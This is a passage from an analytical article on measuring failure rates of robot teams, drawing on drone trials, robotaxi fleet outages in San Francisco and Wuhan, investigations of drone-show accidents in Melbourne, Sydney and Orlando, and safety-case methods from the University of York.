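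This was a common-cause failure, since one gust could bring down any drone with the same weakness. The network was another shared weakness, because all the robots had to restart whenever it did. Adams and colleagues do not say how many drones fell that day or how many robots the team lost during the exercise, so nobody can calculate a loss rate from their paper.

Mixing real and simulated robots created a further danger. The software would assign either kind to a task, and at one point a commander had to manually select only simulated drones because launching a real one could have injured safety staff nearby.

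### The trials of 2026

Recent trials have used smaller teams, and the public accounts contain far less data. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) and the British Army spent eight weeks testing eight drones that an operator commands as a group. The Romanian news agency Mediafax, relaying a British government announcement, reports that they assessed two systems in a realistic military setting, one from Saab-owned BlueBear and the other from a consortium led by Applied Intuition. British operators now have the technology for further flights, and the defence ministry plans more trials in 2026 and 2027.

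The same report describes two other military exercises. The companies Tashi Network and DroneVerse held a trial near Delhi that included a simulated search and rescue, according to the Indian newspaper Business Standard.

| Trial | What took place | What organisers or makers claim | Failure figures given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dstl and British Army | Eight drones, two systems, eight weeks | One operator could manage a whole group | None |
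| British, US and Australian forces, Salisbury Plain | Up to six drones at once searched set areas | The software coordinated the mission | None |
| Lockheed Martin, T-REX exercise | Drones formed a barrier against a hostile swarm | The formation held when some drones lost contact | None |
| Tashi Network and DroneVerse | 72 hours of tests over 20,000 square metres | The other drones took over at once when one had to leave with a low battery | None |

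The Delhi search resembles the hillside most closely, but its area was 75 times smaller. If the area was roughly square, it measured about 140 metres on a side, so the drones were unlikely to lose contact behind a ridge. Business Standard does not give the number of drones. Tashi's chief executive, Amar Bedi, says the trial proved that the drones keep working when their link to a controller fails. In the newspaper's account, the search tested an easier case, in which a drone left because its battery was low.

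Trials by other makers are at an even earlier stage. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reports that Thales has begun flying SwarmMaster, a system that lets one operator direct many drones.

These claims are plausible, since simulated teams have done similar things. But a successful demonstration shows only that a team can do something once, and a rescue service needs to know how often it fails. Dstl's eight weeks of flying could help to answer that if Dstl published the number of missions, the failures and every occasion when safety staff stepped in. For example, two missions each working day would make 80. If none had failed and the missions were independent, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 4%. If staff had stepped in during eight of them, 10% of missions would have needed help, even if every drone returned.

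## What the records of fleets in daily service show

A fleet in daily service runs far more missions than any field trial, in weather that nobody chose, so its records could supply the failure rates that trials lack. But companies often publish only the number of failures or only the *exposure*, such as the flights, miles or hours in which those failures could have happened, and calculating a rate requires both.

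Robotaxis have the richest public record. A robotaxi fleet is a robot team because its cars share roads, software and support staff, so a problem with one car can affect others. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) put the company's fleet at 3,000 cars in February 2026, driving over four million miles and giving over 400,000 rides a week. The fleet has since grown to more than 4,000 cars and about 500,000 paid rides a week, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company.

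Delivery drones need a different unit of exposure. Companies such as Zipline, Wing and Amazon Prime Air advertise total miles or total deliveries, and the choice affects how their loss rates compare. If two companies each lose one drone per 100,000 miles, but one flies 10 miles per delivery and the other flies 2, the first loses a drone every 10,000 deliveries and the second every 50,000. For warehouses, the usual figure is the number of robots (Amazon announced its millionth in 2025), which does not measure exposure because it leaves out how many hours each robot works.

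Reporting rules focus on harm. US drone operators must report accidents that kill or seriously injure someone, and American employers must record workers' injuries. If a drone aborts a delivery and lands safely in a field, or a warehouse robot blocks an aisle for an hour, the event may never enter a public record. Robotaxi companies report crashes to the federal road safety agency. The California Public Utilities Commission also collected counts of collisions and citations, but noted that neither of its robotaxi programmes required detailed information about "stoppage events", in which a car stands still when it should be moving. The lack of this information became important in December 2025.

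### A rate from 1.7 million miles

In early 2026, seven self-driving companies answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is the reply from the truck company Aurora. In its letter, Nuro reported over 1.7 million autonomous miles on public roads and no at-fault incidents, the two numbers needed to calculate an at-fault incident rate.

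Nuro reported no at-fault incidents in 1.7 million miles. By the rule of three, the 95% confidence interval runs from zero to 3/1.7, or about 1.8 at-fault incidents per million miles, which is roughly one every 570,000 miles. Both of the reported numbers come from Nuro, and "at-fault" excludes any crash that Nuro blames on someone else. The company has been testing since 2018, and the letter does not separate miles with a safety driver on board from those without.

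Miles driven with older software are also weaker evidence about the current version. If Nuro had driven only the last 200,000 of those miles with its current software, counting only those would raise the bound to 15 incidents per million miles. Excluding all the earlier miles would be too strict, because most updates leave much of the software unchanged. But someone has to justify which earlier miles still count, and a company's running total includes them all.

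In its letter, Waymo claims that over 127 million miles its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers had in the same areas. The precision of that percentage depends on the number of crashes. If human drivers would have had 30 and the robotaxis had three, the 95% interval for the reduction would run from 71% to 98%. With 300 and 30, it would narrow to between 86% and 93%. Either result would be strong evidence that each car crashes less, but wouldn't show what happens when hundreds of cars meet the same problem in the same hour.

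### The evening San Francisco lost power

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they may also ask a human *remote assistance* agent to confirm that it is safe to go. These agents answer questions and suggest paths but do not steer. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller.

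Waymo later told the state regulator that the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests began to far exceed their usual volume. Agents took longer to answer, so some cars waited at the junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and started parking the cars or calling them back to their depots.

In March 2026, San Francisco officials held a hearing on the consequences of Waymo robotaxis stalling during a power outage the previous December. The published counts come from Waymo, the county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026), and reports by ABC7 News (*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*) and KTVU (*Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*).

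| Event | Count | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Dark signals crossed (Waymo) | Over 7,000 | How long the cars waited first |
| Stops of two minutes or more (ABC7 News) | Nearly 1,600 | How many different cars stopped |
| Cars that people had to retrieve (SFCTA) | At least 63 | How long each one blocked the road |
| Cars that directly hindered emergency services (SFCTA) | At least 3 | Delays other than one ambulance's 40 minutes |
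| Dispatchers' calls to Waymo's hotline (KTVU) | 31 | How long most callers waited |

One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). A stalled car also delayed firefighters on their way to a substation fire.

Waymo describes the 7,000 crossings as successes, and they are good evidence that a single car can handle a dark signal. But a crossing could count as a success even if the car first waited ten minutes for an answer. The fleet made roughly one long stop for every four or five dark signals it crossed, although some of those stops may have been in traffic elsewhere.

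The figure of 1,600 must refer to stops, with many cars stopping more than once. SFCTA wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that Waymo had only a little over 800 cars in the whole Bay Area.

### Why the queue grew so fast

This could happen without any car breaking down. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' own software did not seem to have failed, and called the incident an "operational management failure". It was also a common-cause failure, because all the cars depended on the same small group of people.

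Such a group can be overwhelmed suddenly, as an invented example shows. Suppose 250 cars are driving in the dark part of the city, and each reaches a dark signal every two and a half minutes while moving. Twenty agents are free to help, and each request takes 30 seconds, so together they can answer 40 a minute.

| Share of dark signals where a car asks for help | Cars stopped at any moment | Length of each stop |
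|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14 | 30 seconds |
| 60% | 83 | About 2 minutes |

When the share of signals where cars ask for help doubles, six times as many cars stand still. The agents can keep up with requests at the lower share but not at the higher one, where stopped cars accumulate until those still moving make only 40 requests a minute.

Adding spare cars makes this worse. If the company sends out 50 more cars in the second case, the agents still answer only 40 requests a minute, so the same number of cars keep moving and all 50 extra cars end up in the queue, where each blocks a little more road. In the *k*-out-of-*N* model, by contrast, every added robot improves the team's chances.

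The example leaves out some effects seen on real streets. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that photographs from that evening show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. An agent may then have to free one particular car before the next can move, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks. Lost connections could also have delayed help, but Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog, and the public figures are not enough to separate the two causes.

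The hillside supervisor could face a small version of the same queue. If low cloud makes all eight drones request help at once and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, the last drone waits four minutes, which is more than an eighth of its battery life.

### What Waymo changed, and what went wrong next

Waymo sent all its cars a software update that tells them when a regional power cut is under way, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also revised its procedures for outages, gave its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for ranking urgent problems. Representatives told the March hearing that the company could now bring in staff more easily during major incidents, but would not say how many people it had added.

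The update should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks that Waymo had considered worthwhile. Waymo has not published how often agents stopped a car from making a mistake at a dark signal, so it is unclear whether the shorter queue is worth losing those checks. The 7,000 crossings took place under the old rule, with people confirming some of them, so they are weaker evidence about cars that request confirmation less often.

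Later disruptions had other triggers. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports that on 4 July 2026, crowds, traffic and road closures after a fireworks display trapped about a dozen Waymo cars in San Francisco, some for so long that their batteries ran out. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the company paused its service in the city on 18 November because several cars had got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. An update about power cuts would not help with either problem. In the terms of Prorok and colleagues, Waymo made its fleet more robust against a disturbance it now knew about, which is different from making it resilient to new ones.

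That same November, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the United States. California had called its cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. The regulator's decision can be justified despite the company's low crash rate, because an average over all roads can be excellent even when performance in one rare setting is poor.

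### A hundred cars stop in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and later said nobody had been injured, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer's estimate that at least 100 cars stopped. ForkLog's *Apollo Go robotaxi malfunction leads to road accidents* (2026) puts Apollo Go's Wuhan fleet at over 1,000 cars and cites a journalist's post saying that the stopped cars had caused crashes and that some passengers were trapped for more than an hour.

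Police attributed the Wuhan outage to a "system failure", which could mean almost anything. Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that a recorded message told passengers of a "network issue". A professor at Tongji University thought a communication breakdown more likely than many separate faults. The trouble seems to have begun inside Baidu's own system, unlike San Francisco's, which began with an event outside the fleet. China then suspended new robotaxi licences and stopped companies from adding cars to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026).

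Wuhan also shows why an average per vehicle can mislead. Suppose one fleet of 1,000 cars has ten stalls every evening, in scattered places, while another of the same size has none for nine evenings and 100 on the tenth. In both fleets, a car has an average 1% chance of stalling on any evening. If recovery crews can clear 20 cars an hour, the first fleet never blocks the roads for more than half an hour, but the second could block them for up to five hours on the tenth evening, which is too long for ambulances to wait if an earthquake strikes that evening.

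Driving more miles does little to show how often such evenings occur. Waymo's fleet drives about 200 million miles a year, enough to estimate the rate of fairly rare crashes. For a citywide stoppage, the unit of exposure is closer to a year of the whole fleet's service. If a fleet has one such stoppage in a year, the 95% interval for its rate runs from about once in 40 years to about 5.6 times a year. A company can learn faster by causing the overload on purpose, for example by simulating a power cut and measuring how long requests wait.

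### How to count human help

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. This ratio is not directly comparable with one supervisor for eight drones, because the jobs differ. A Waymo agent answers a question, usually within seconds, and returns to a pool that serves the whole fleet, without watching any particular car. The ratio also leaves out roadside crews and counts every car in the fleet, including those parked at a depot.

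Waymo's published figures set an upper limit on the help its cars receive. Seventy agents work 11,760 hours a week between them. Even if they were never idle, they could spend less than 1 minute and 50 seconds on average on each of the 400,000 rides, so people are not driving these cars remotely for most of the journey. But the limit is too high to show whether a car asks for help once a month or several times a ride.

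The request rate would settle that. The share of the agents' time that requests take up is

*U* = *N* × *q* × *s* / *c*,

where *N* is the number of cars in service, *q* the requests each car makes per hour, *s* the hours an agent needs per request and *c* the number of agents. When *U* reaches one, a backlog begins. With 3,000 cars, 70 agents and 30 seconds per request, that happens at 2.8 requests per car per hour. A fleet that normally makes 0.3 could absorb a ninefold rise, while one that makes 2 could not absorb even a 50% rise. Both would have the same 43 cars per agent.

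All seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often people help their cars, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo called the figure a trade secret. It also argued that the raw number is not material, because its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. That is a fair objection to publishing only a total, but it is also a reason to publish more detail. The useful counts are how many requests an agent answered, how many made a car stand and wait, which mattered most on 20 December, and how many changed what the car did.

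Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and that this share has since fallen to about 6%. Its cars have clearly got better at handling obstacles relative to other problems. But Motional has not disclosed the total number of interactions, so we can't tell whether its cars now need less help overall.

The senator's report discusses *latency*, the time a message takes to travel between a car and an agent, at length. Averages ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, with Waymo at 150 for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Latency matters if a person steers the car, but it would not have predicted the San Francisco backlog, where cars stood for two minutes or more because no agent was free. The longest time that a request waits for an agent on the fleet's worst day is more revealing.

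Help can also be wrong. The companies all assured the senator that their cars would reject dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from an agent and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. A count that treated every answered request as a solved problem would have missed this case.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says it monitors how busy its agents are across the fleet and can take robotaxis out of service, call in more agents or move requests to another centre. Aurora's safeguard is in each truck, which should make itself safe if its request goes unanswered, for example by pulling off the freeway. This is sensible for one truck, but if a hundred lost contact together, they could all need somewhere to stop at once. Zoox's approach deals with the queue of requests directly, although the company has published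 no results from using it under heavy load.

### What companies choose to disclose

In January 2026, a Waymo representative told officials that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" during the blackout. He declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Nearly 1,600 long stops came up at the hearing two months later. His statement was compatible with that number, since few of the stops involved an emergency vehicle, but it had given the impression of a much smaller disruption.

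Even at the hearing, the company would not disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have enough staff to respond faster. A California law makes it easier to check how quickly staff answer emergency calls. From July 2026, robotaxi operators must run a phone line on which emergency services can reach a person within 30 seconds.

City agencies keep some records of their own. San Francisco's bus drivers have logged more than 100 problems with Waymo cars, according to GSMinfo. These logs include events that a company might not count, but they cannot be used to calculate the rate of problems, because nobody records how often a bus passes a Waymo car without incident.

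### Loss rates in wartime

Drone losses in the war in Ukraine far exceed those of any civilian fleet. A report for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, estimated that a small multi-rotor drone survived about three flights in the first months of the war, and a fixed-wing drone about six (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022, *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*). The multi-rotor figure implies a loss on roughly one flight in three, compared with the one in twenty assumed in the hillside example.

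Electronic jamming was an important cause of failed missions, and such losses tend to come in clusters. The figures are dated, because both sides in the war keep changing their equipment, and they mix technical faults with enemy fire, so they cannot be used as a failure rate for a rescue team. They do show that a record of flights without jamming is little evidence of how drones will perform under it. If a manufacturer claims that its drones can work without radio contact or satellite positioning, the evidence has to come from flights on which they had neither.

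## What investigations of drone accidents found

Fleet records can show how often robots fail, but rarely why. Accident investigators reconstruct a single failure from logs, video and interviews, and can show how several small problems combined to cause it.

On the evening of 14 July 2023, a company launched 500 drones for a light show over Victoria Harbour in Docklands, Melbourne, and lost 427 of them in the water. Divers recovered 236. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) published its final report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*, two years later. Much of the report's detail comes from the ground computer, which recorded its screen and the crew's voices from 50 minutes before the launch.

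Each drone in this team followed its own preprogrammed list of timed points in the air, at times only about 1.5 metres from its nearest neighbours. None had sensors for avoiding collisions, so every drone had to be in the right place at the right time to keep the team safe. Satellite positioning alone is accurate only to several metres, so a receiver on the ground supplied corrections that reduced the error to centimetres.

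### The decision to launch

The manufacturer's wind limit was 8 metres a second. The crew measured the wind on the ground with a handheld instrument, and four readings between 17:50 and 18:17 were between 5.5 and 7 metres a second. The pilot in command also mentioned several gusts of 29 kilometres an hour, which is almost exactly the limit. But the pilot remembered the limit as 24 to 25 kilometres an hour, so by the pilot's own figures the gusts were already too strong. The ATSB's list of readings also includes a gust of 29 knots, nearly twice the limit, at the same minute, so one of the two units is probably wrong.

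The crew expected the wind to ease before the show, but the latest forecast for an airport 11 kilometres away showed it easing only from 22:00, three and a half hours after the launch. The pilot pointed out that the wind readings came from ground level and that the wind was probably stronger higher up. The copilot replied that they only had to get the drones off the ground and over the dock.

The crew could have sent up a single drone to measure the wind at the show's altitude. The company had added this option to its wind plan five weeks earlier, but not to the checklists that crews used. The day's checklist included a wind reading every five minutes in the last half hour "if the pilot has capacity". The pilot had very little capacity because a boat's mast stood in the drones' path, and moving the show to avoid it took up 18 of the last 30 minutes. The pilot had never used the function for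 moving the show and had to get help by telephone, while someone familiar with it would have needed about five minutes. The last wind reading came 13 minutes before the launch.

The crew was also under pressure to fly. The harbour authority had closed the water for only 15 minutes from 18:30 and had refused a request for a later slot. The client wanted an answer, and the company's new chief executive had come to watch. The copilot had flown only one show in the previous six months but, as the company's chief pilot, outranked the pilot in command. The company had never cancelled a show because of wind. The pilot's 32 earlier shows and training flights had passed without incident, but by the rule of three this shows only that the accident rate was probably below about 9% in similar weather.

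The final item on the pre-flight checklist was the pilot's level of confidence. The pilot answered "terrified", possibly as a joke, and the drones took off a minute later.

### Two and a half minutes

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot orders the launch, and a ten-second countdown starts |
| About 18:30:40 | 45 drones are out of position, 15 seconds after the first take-off |
| 18:31:05 | The pilot warns people nearby that drones may fall on them |
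| 18:31:11 | The swarm starts to move towards the show area |
| 18:31:33 | Drones at the top are falling into others |
| By 18:31:41 | More than half of the swarm shows errors |
| 18:31:43 | The pilot orders the drones to hold position, but has not selected any, so the order fails |
| 18:31:48 | A second order reaches every drone still in contact |
| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The computer loses contact with almost 400 drones |

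The wind passed the limit within 20 seconds of the launch order. As the swarm climbed towards the show area, the wind speed rose from 8.3 to 18.5 metres a second in 40 seconds. Wind force grows roughly with the square of wind speed, so the strongest wind pushed on the drones about five times as hard as wind at the limit would have.

A drone with four rotors leans into the wind to stay in place, which directs part of its thrust sideways. The flight logs show tilts of up to 53 degrees, with the motors at full power. At that angle, only 60% of the thrust points upwards (cos 53° = 0.60), so the drone needs about 1.7 times the thrust of a level hover (1/0.60) to stay at the same height. The motors could not produce that much, and the drones sank.

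The order to hold position looks much worse now than it did at the time. The ATSB writes in its summary that failsafe modes led most of the drones down to the water, but the body of the report supports a different explanation. Most drones were still trying to hold position when they lost contact, and they descended because they lacked lift, not because a failsafe made them land.

The manufacturer analysed the logs, which came only from drones that had stayed out of the water. It had an interest in blaming the weather and the pilot, but the wind speeds in the screen recording support its conclusion about the wind. Camera footage also matched the drones' reported positions, which makes it less likely that someone fed them false satellite signals.

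### Warnings on the screen

The pilot's screen showed the wind speed in the upper right corner throughout the flight. The manufacturer had added the reading in a software update a few months earlier, and at least one other pilot at the company knew about it, but the pilot and copilot did not. Both said they would have stopped the show if they had seen the reading. The company had given no formal training on the new version and had no way of checking that every pilot understood it.

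The software gave no alarm when the wind passed the limit. The ATSB lists this as a factor that increased risk, but not as a cause of the accident, because nobody can tell whether an alarm would have made the problem clear to a crew that didn't know about the wind reading. That caution is reasonable, since dozens of other warnings were already on the screen. But those warnings showed only that drones were out of place, and a wind alarm would have shown why. According to the ATSB's *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025), the manufacturer was considering adding one.

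The software's warnings about position errors were designed for individual drones. It coloured these errors blue, its lowest level of urgency, and pilots were to step in only if a drone kept drifting further away. This is sensible for one drone, but it can miss a fault that affects many. If 1% of drones drifted at random, a swarm of 500 would have about five out of place, and 45 at once would be practically impossible without a shared cause. The software also had pop-up warnings for problems that affected many drones, but the examples in the report are failed uploads and failed commands. A warning that counted drones out of position could have given the crew about half a minute to stop the swarm before it left the launch site.

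The warning for a single drone also came late for such a dense formation, appearing only once the drone was more than 0.8 metres from its target. The drones were 36 centimetres wide, so if the 1.5-metre spacing is measured between their centres, two neighbours could touch after each drifted 0.57 metres towards the other.

Since the accident, the company has introduced test flights to measure the wind, several points at which the crew can stop the launch, and a second fully approved pilot at every show. The test flights would probably have prevented this accident, because a single drone sent up beforehand would have met much the same wind.

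### Sydney, 2026

On 25 May 2026, 89 drones fell during a display of about 1,000 over Cockle Bay, part of Sydney Harbour. The operator, SkyMagic, blamed an "unforeseen change in the radio frequency", according to SBS News' *The 'anomaly' that derailed Vivid Sydney's biggest-ever drone show*. The company said the change made the drones' positions less accurate and some began to land as a failsafe. Drones that reached the geofence, a virtual boundary around the flying area, shut down their motors and fell. The problem had not appeared in testing, in rehearsal or in the checks just before take-off.

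The rest of the fleet survived. In a statement quoted in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video As Nearly 90 Drones Plummet*, SkyMagic said its pilots ordered the fleet to stop in the air, assessed the situation and then sent the unaffected drones home. The Docklands pilot had tried almost the same thing. If SkyMagic's account is right, the order worked in Sydney because most of the drones could still hold their positions, whereas the wind at Docklands prevented the drones from doing so. A pilot who does not know the cause of a fault therefore cannot be sure that stopping is safe.

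So far, the only source for the radio explanation is the operator, SkyMagic. The ATSB (2026) opened investigation AO-2026-080 and classed the accident partly as a data-link problem. That fits SkyMagic's account but is not a finding. In late May 2026 the ATSB was still collecting evidence and expected to publish a final report in the last quarter of the year. Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound* quotes SkyMagic's head of operations as saying that early signs pointed away from foul play, but that the company was still looking into every possibility. According to 1News' *Drone show fail at Sydney light spectacular brings safety risk* (2026), SkyMagic also said its crew had handled the situation perfectly, but an operator is poorly placed to judge that before the investigation ends.

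Accounts also conflict over where the drones came down. SkyMagic said none had left the show's safety boundary, and a festival spokesperson told SBS News that, to the organisers' knowledge, none had landed outside the exclusion zone. But witnesses saw drones hit a marina wharf. Cove (2026) reports in *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash sends drones falling* that 83 fell into the water and six landed on boardwalks and a bridge.

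Both sides could be right, because a geofence limits where drones fly, while an exclusion zone is a wider area that the operator keeps clear of the public. The zone is wider because a drone whose motors stop keeps moving sideways as it falls. A fall from 100 metres takes about 4.5 seconds, so a drone flying outwards at 10 metres a second could travel up to 45 metres further before it lands. If the boardwalks and the bridge were inside a closed zone, the zone worked as intended, but if people were walking on them, it was too small or the operator had not cleared it. Settling this requires a map of the zone, the landing points and a record of where people stood.

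At Docklands, the wind that pushed the drones out of position also increased the safety margin they needed. The size of the exclusion zone depended on the height of the show and assumed a wind no stronger than the drones' limit. The operator's rules required at least 70 metres, but the pilot had left only about 47 to 54 metres between the geofence and a public jetty. The ATSB calculated that the drones would have needed more than 100 metres in a wind of twice the limit. At least 11 drones crossed the geofence, though nobody knows whether any left the exclusion zone.

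Two robotics professors argue in ScienceAlert's *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026) that how a system responds to a failure matters more than the failure itself. They say that in Sydney the safety procedures took effect and nobody was hurt. The general point is sound, but the lack of injuries is weaker evidence because it also depends on where spectators happened to be standing when six drones came down on solid surfaces.

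### Orlando and Amazon's delivery drones

On 21 December 2024, drones collided and fell during a holiday show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, and one of them seriously injured a seven-year-old boy. According to preliminary findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the show's alignment was off by seven degrees and a file of launch settings had not loaded properly. Together, these setup errors shifted the flight path closer to the audience.

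Turning a drone show by seven degrees moves a drone that is 100 metres from the pivot by about 12 metres. The drone can follow its path perfectly and still be much too close to people. A monitor that compares each drone's position with its planned position would not detect the misalignment, because the planned positions have moved too.

NTSB documents also describe two Amazon delivery drones that crashed within minutes of each other in December 2024, in light rain at a test site in Oregon. The rain caused false readings from their lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. The software then registered the drones as having landed and switched off their motors in mid-air. The drones lacked the switches that an earlier model used to confirm contact with the ground. Amazon has disputed that the switches would have prevented the crashes. In October 2025, two more of its drones hit the same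 crane in Arizona within minutes of each other.

In both cases, the second drone met the same conditions with the same software and made the same mistake. Spacing and crossing paths had little to do with these accidents, because delivery drones fly separately. A rule grounding the rest of the fleet after an unexplained crash could have protected the second drone, if it took effect quickly enough.

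### Failsafes for one drone and for hundreds

In each of these accidents except the crane collisions, a response meant to make a drone safe failed, brought drones down, or had nothing to detect because of a mistake made before take-off. The Docklands drones had four main responses, which show how the number of drones changes the risk.

| Response | Why it suits one drone | What can go wrong with hundreds |
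|---|---|---|
| Hold position | It gives the pilot time to think | If the wind is too strong for one, it may be too strong for all |
| Return to the launch site | It saves the drone | Paths cross, and the drones cannot see one another |
| Land directly below | It ends the flight quickly | Drones in upper layers come down on lower ones |
| Stop the motors outside the geofence | It keeps a stray drone from flying further | Falling drones can hit others |

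Some of these problems would also occur with a single drone. One drone told to hold its position in that wind would have sunk too, because the order did not suit the weather. Returning to the launch site, however, becomes more dangerous as the number of drones grows. The ATSB notes that pilots preferred this option for single drones or small groups, because sending the whole swarm back would probably cause many collisions.

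Small teams can avoid this in simple ways. If the eight drones on the hillside fly home at heights 5 metres apart, they need a band of air only 35 metres deep, while a swarm of 500 would need about 2.5 kilometres. If the drones leave for home five seconds apart, the last of eight sets off after 35 seconds. The last of 500 would wait nearly 42 minutes, but the Docklands drones could hover for at most 26. A large swarm therefore needs a coordinated descent, planned and tested before the show.

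Emergency procedures that people carry out have the same weakness. When a drone's autopilot failed at Docklands, the pilot was supposed to order it home and, if that did not work, fly it back by hand. The pilot had never seen more than one such failure at a time, but that evening there were about ten. The crew spent 38 seconds on one drone that flew away before the copilot shut down its motors. At that pace, ten drones would have taken more than six minutes, but the computer lost contact with most of the swarm about a minute after the first autopilot failure.

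### From light shows to search teams

Investigations of this kind cannot give a failure rate, because they do not cover the shows that went well. They also make failsafes look worse than they are, because investigators rarely write a report about a drone that lost its signal, flew home and landed.

A problem that precedes an accident does not necessarily contribute to it. The pilot had programmed the Docklands show to fly higher than its permit allowed, but the ATSB concluded that this did not contribute to the accident. The missing wind alarm may not have contributed either. The evidence is much stronger that strong wind made the drones tilt, which made them lose height, because recordings, flight logs and basic physics all support this explanation.

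That chain would apply to any drone, including those on the hillside. The collisions are less relevant to a search team, which may keep its drones hundreds of metres apart and let them change course, while light-show drones fly a metre or two apart on fixed paths. A search drone that works out the wind speed from its tilt, as the Docklands software did, could warn its teammates to stay low or turn back.

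When an adaptive team reassigns a lost drone's work, it protects the search against one broken drone, but it can also send healthy drones one after another into the hazard that brought down the first. A preprogrammed show does not have this danger. Suppose a gust over the upper slope brings down drone five, and the team auctions its unfinished squares. The nearest drone wins them, flies into the same wind and falls, and the next-nearest drone then takes over both sets. The team should therefore treat an unexplained loss as a possible warning about the area and keep drones out of it until the supervisor or another sensor can rule out a shared cause.

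## How safety arguments and regulators assess robot teams

People can rely on a rule about unexplained losses only if they have good reason to believe that the software follows it and that it covers the danger. A safety case sets out such reasons so that people outside the design team can check them.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case makes a *claim* about a system, such as "the eight drones stay at least 5 metres apart". It presents *evidence*, which is what engineers have proved, measured or observed, and an *argument* that explains why this evidence supports the claim. For the drones, the evidence might be a proof and a set of outdoor flights, and the argument would have to show that their radios deliver messages on the hillside where they fly as promptly as the proof assumes. The argument is easy to leave out because a thick file of test reports can look convincing without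 it.

Many engineers draw the safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which breaks a large claim into smaller ones until each is supported by a piece of evidence. This makes unsupported claims easy to find.

Safety cases are common in older industries. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) notes that American regulators ask makers of infusion pumps for them, and that standards for road vehicles and railway electronics recommend them. Their use in aviation is less settled. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) cites NASA authors who consider an assurance case, the more general term, the best way to organise evidence about increasingly autonomous aircraft, but adds that the European aviation regulator's guidance on machine learning did not explicitly mention assurance cases.

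### Two methods from York

Engineers at the University of York have published step-by-step methods for building these cases. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, deal with a single learned component. For the hillside's person detector, the six stages of AMLAS might go as follows:

1. Scope: engineers work out how the detector affects safety. A missed person may stay on the hill overnight.
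2. Requirements: they turn this into something measurable, such as detecting at least 40% of people from 80 metres up.
3. Data: they collect images that match the hillside, including pines, snow and people lying down.
4. Learning: they train the detector and record why they chose its design.
5. Verification: they test it on images that played no part in the training.
6. Deployment: they install it on the drone and test the two together.

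Each stage produces both engineering work and part of the safety argument. The method assumes that training ends before the flight, so a detector that kept learning during the flight would need more than the method provides.

A drone can be dangerous even if its detector works well. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole system and its surroundings in eight stages. The guidance first appeared in 2022, and version 1.1 dates from July 2026. Engineers start by describing where the system will operate and which situations there could be hazardous. They then decide how it can work safely, derive requirements and check the design. Another stage covers operation outside the intended context, such as when cloud surrounds a drone meant for clear air.

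That stage matters most in an open world, but SACE covers it only in part. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024), which builds on SACE, describes it as suited to "complex but known design domains". Engineers can use SACE to plan what a drone does after leaving its domain, but not to list every way it could leave. The drone also has to detect that it has left.

Both methods keep ordinary safety engineering. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, also at York, argue that existing processes still apply but need additions, above all where learned software handles perception and decisions.

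### Requirements for a swarm in a cloakroom

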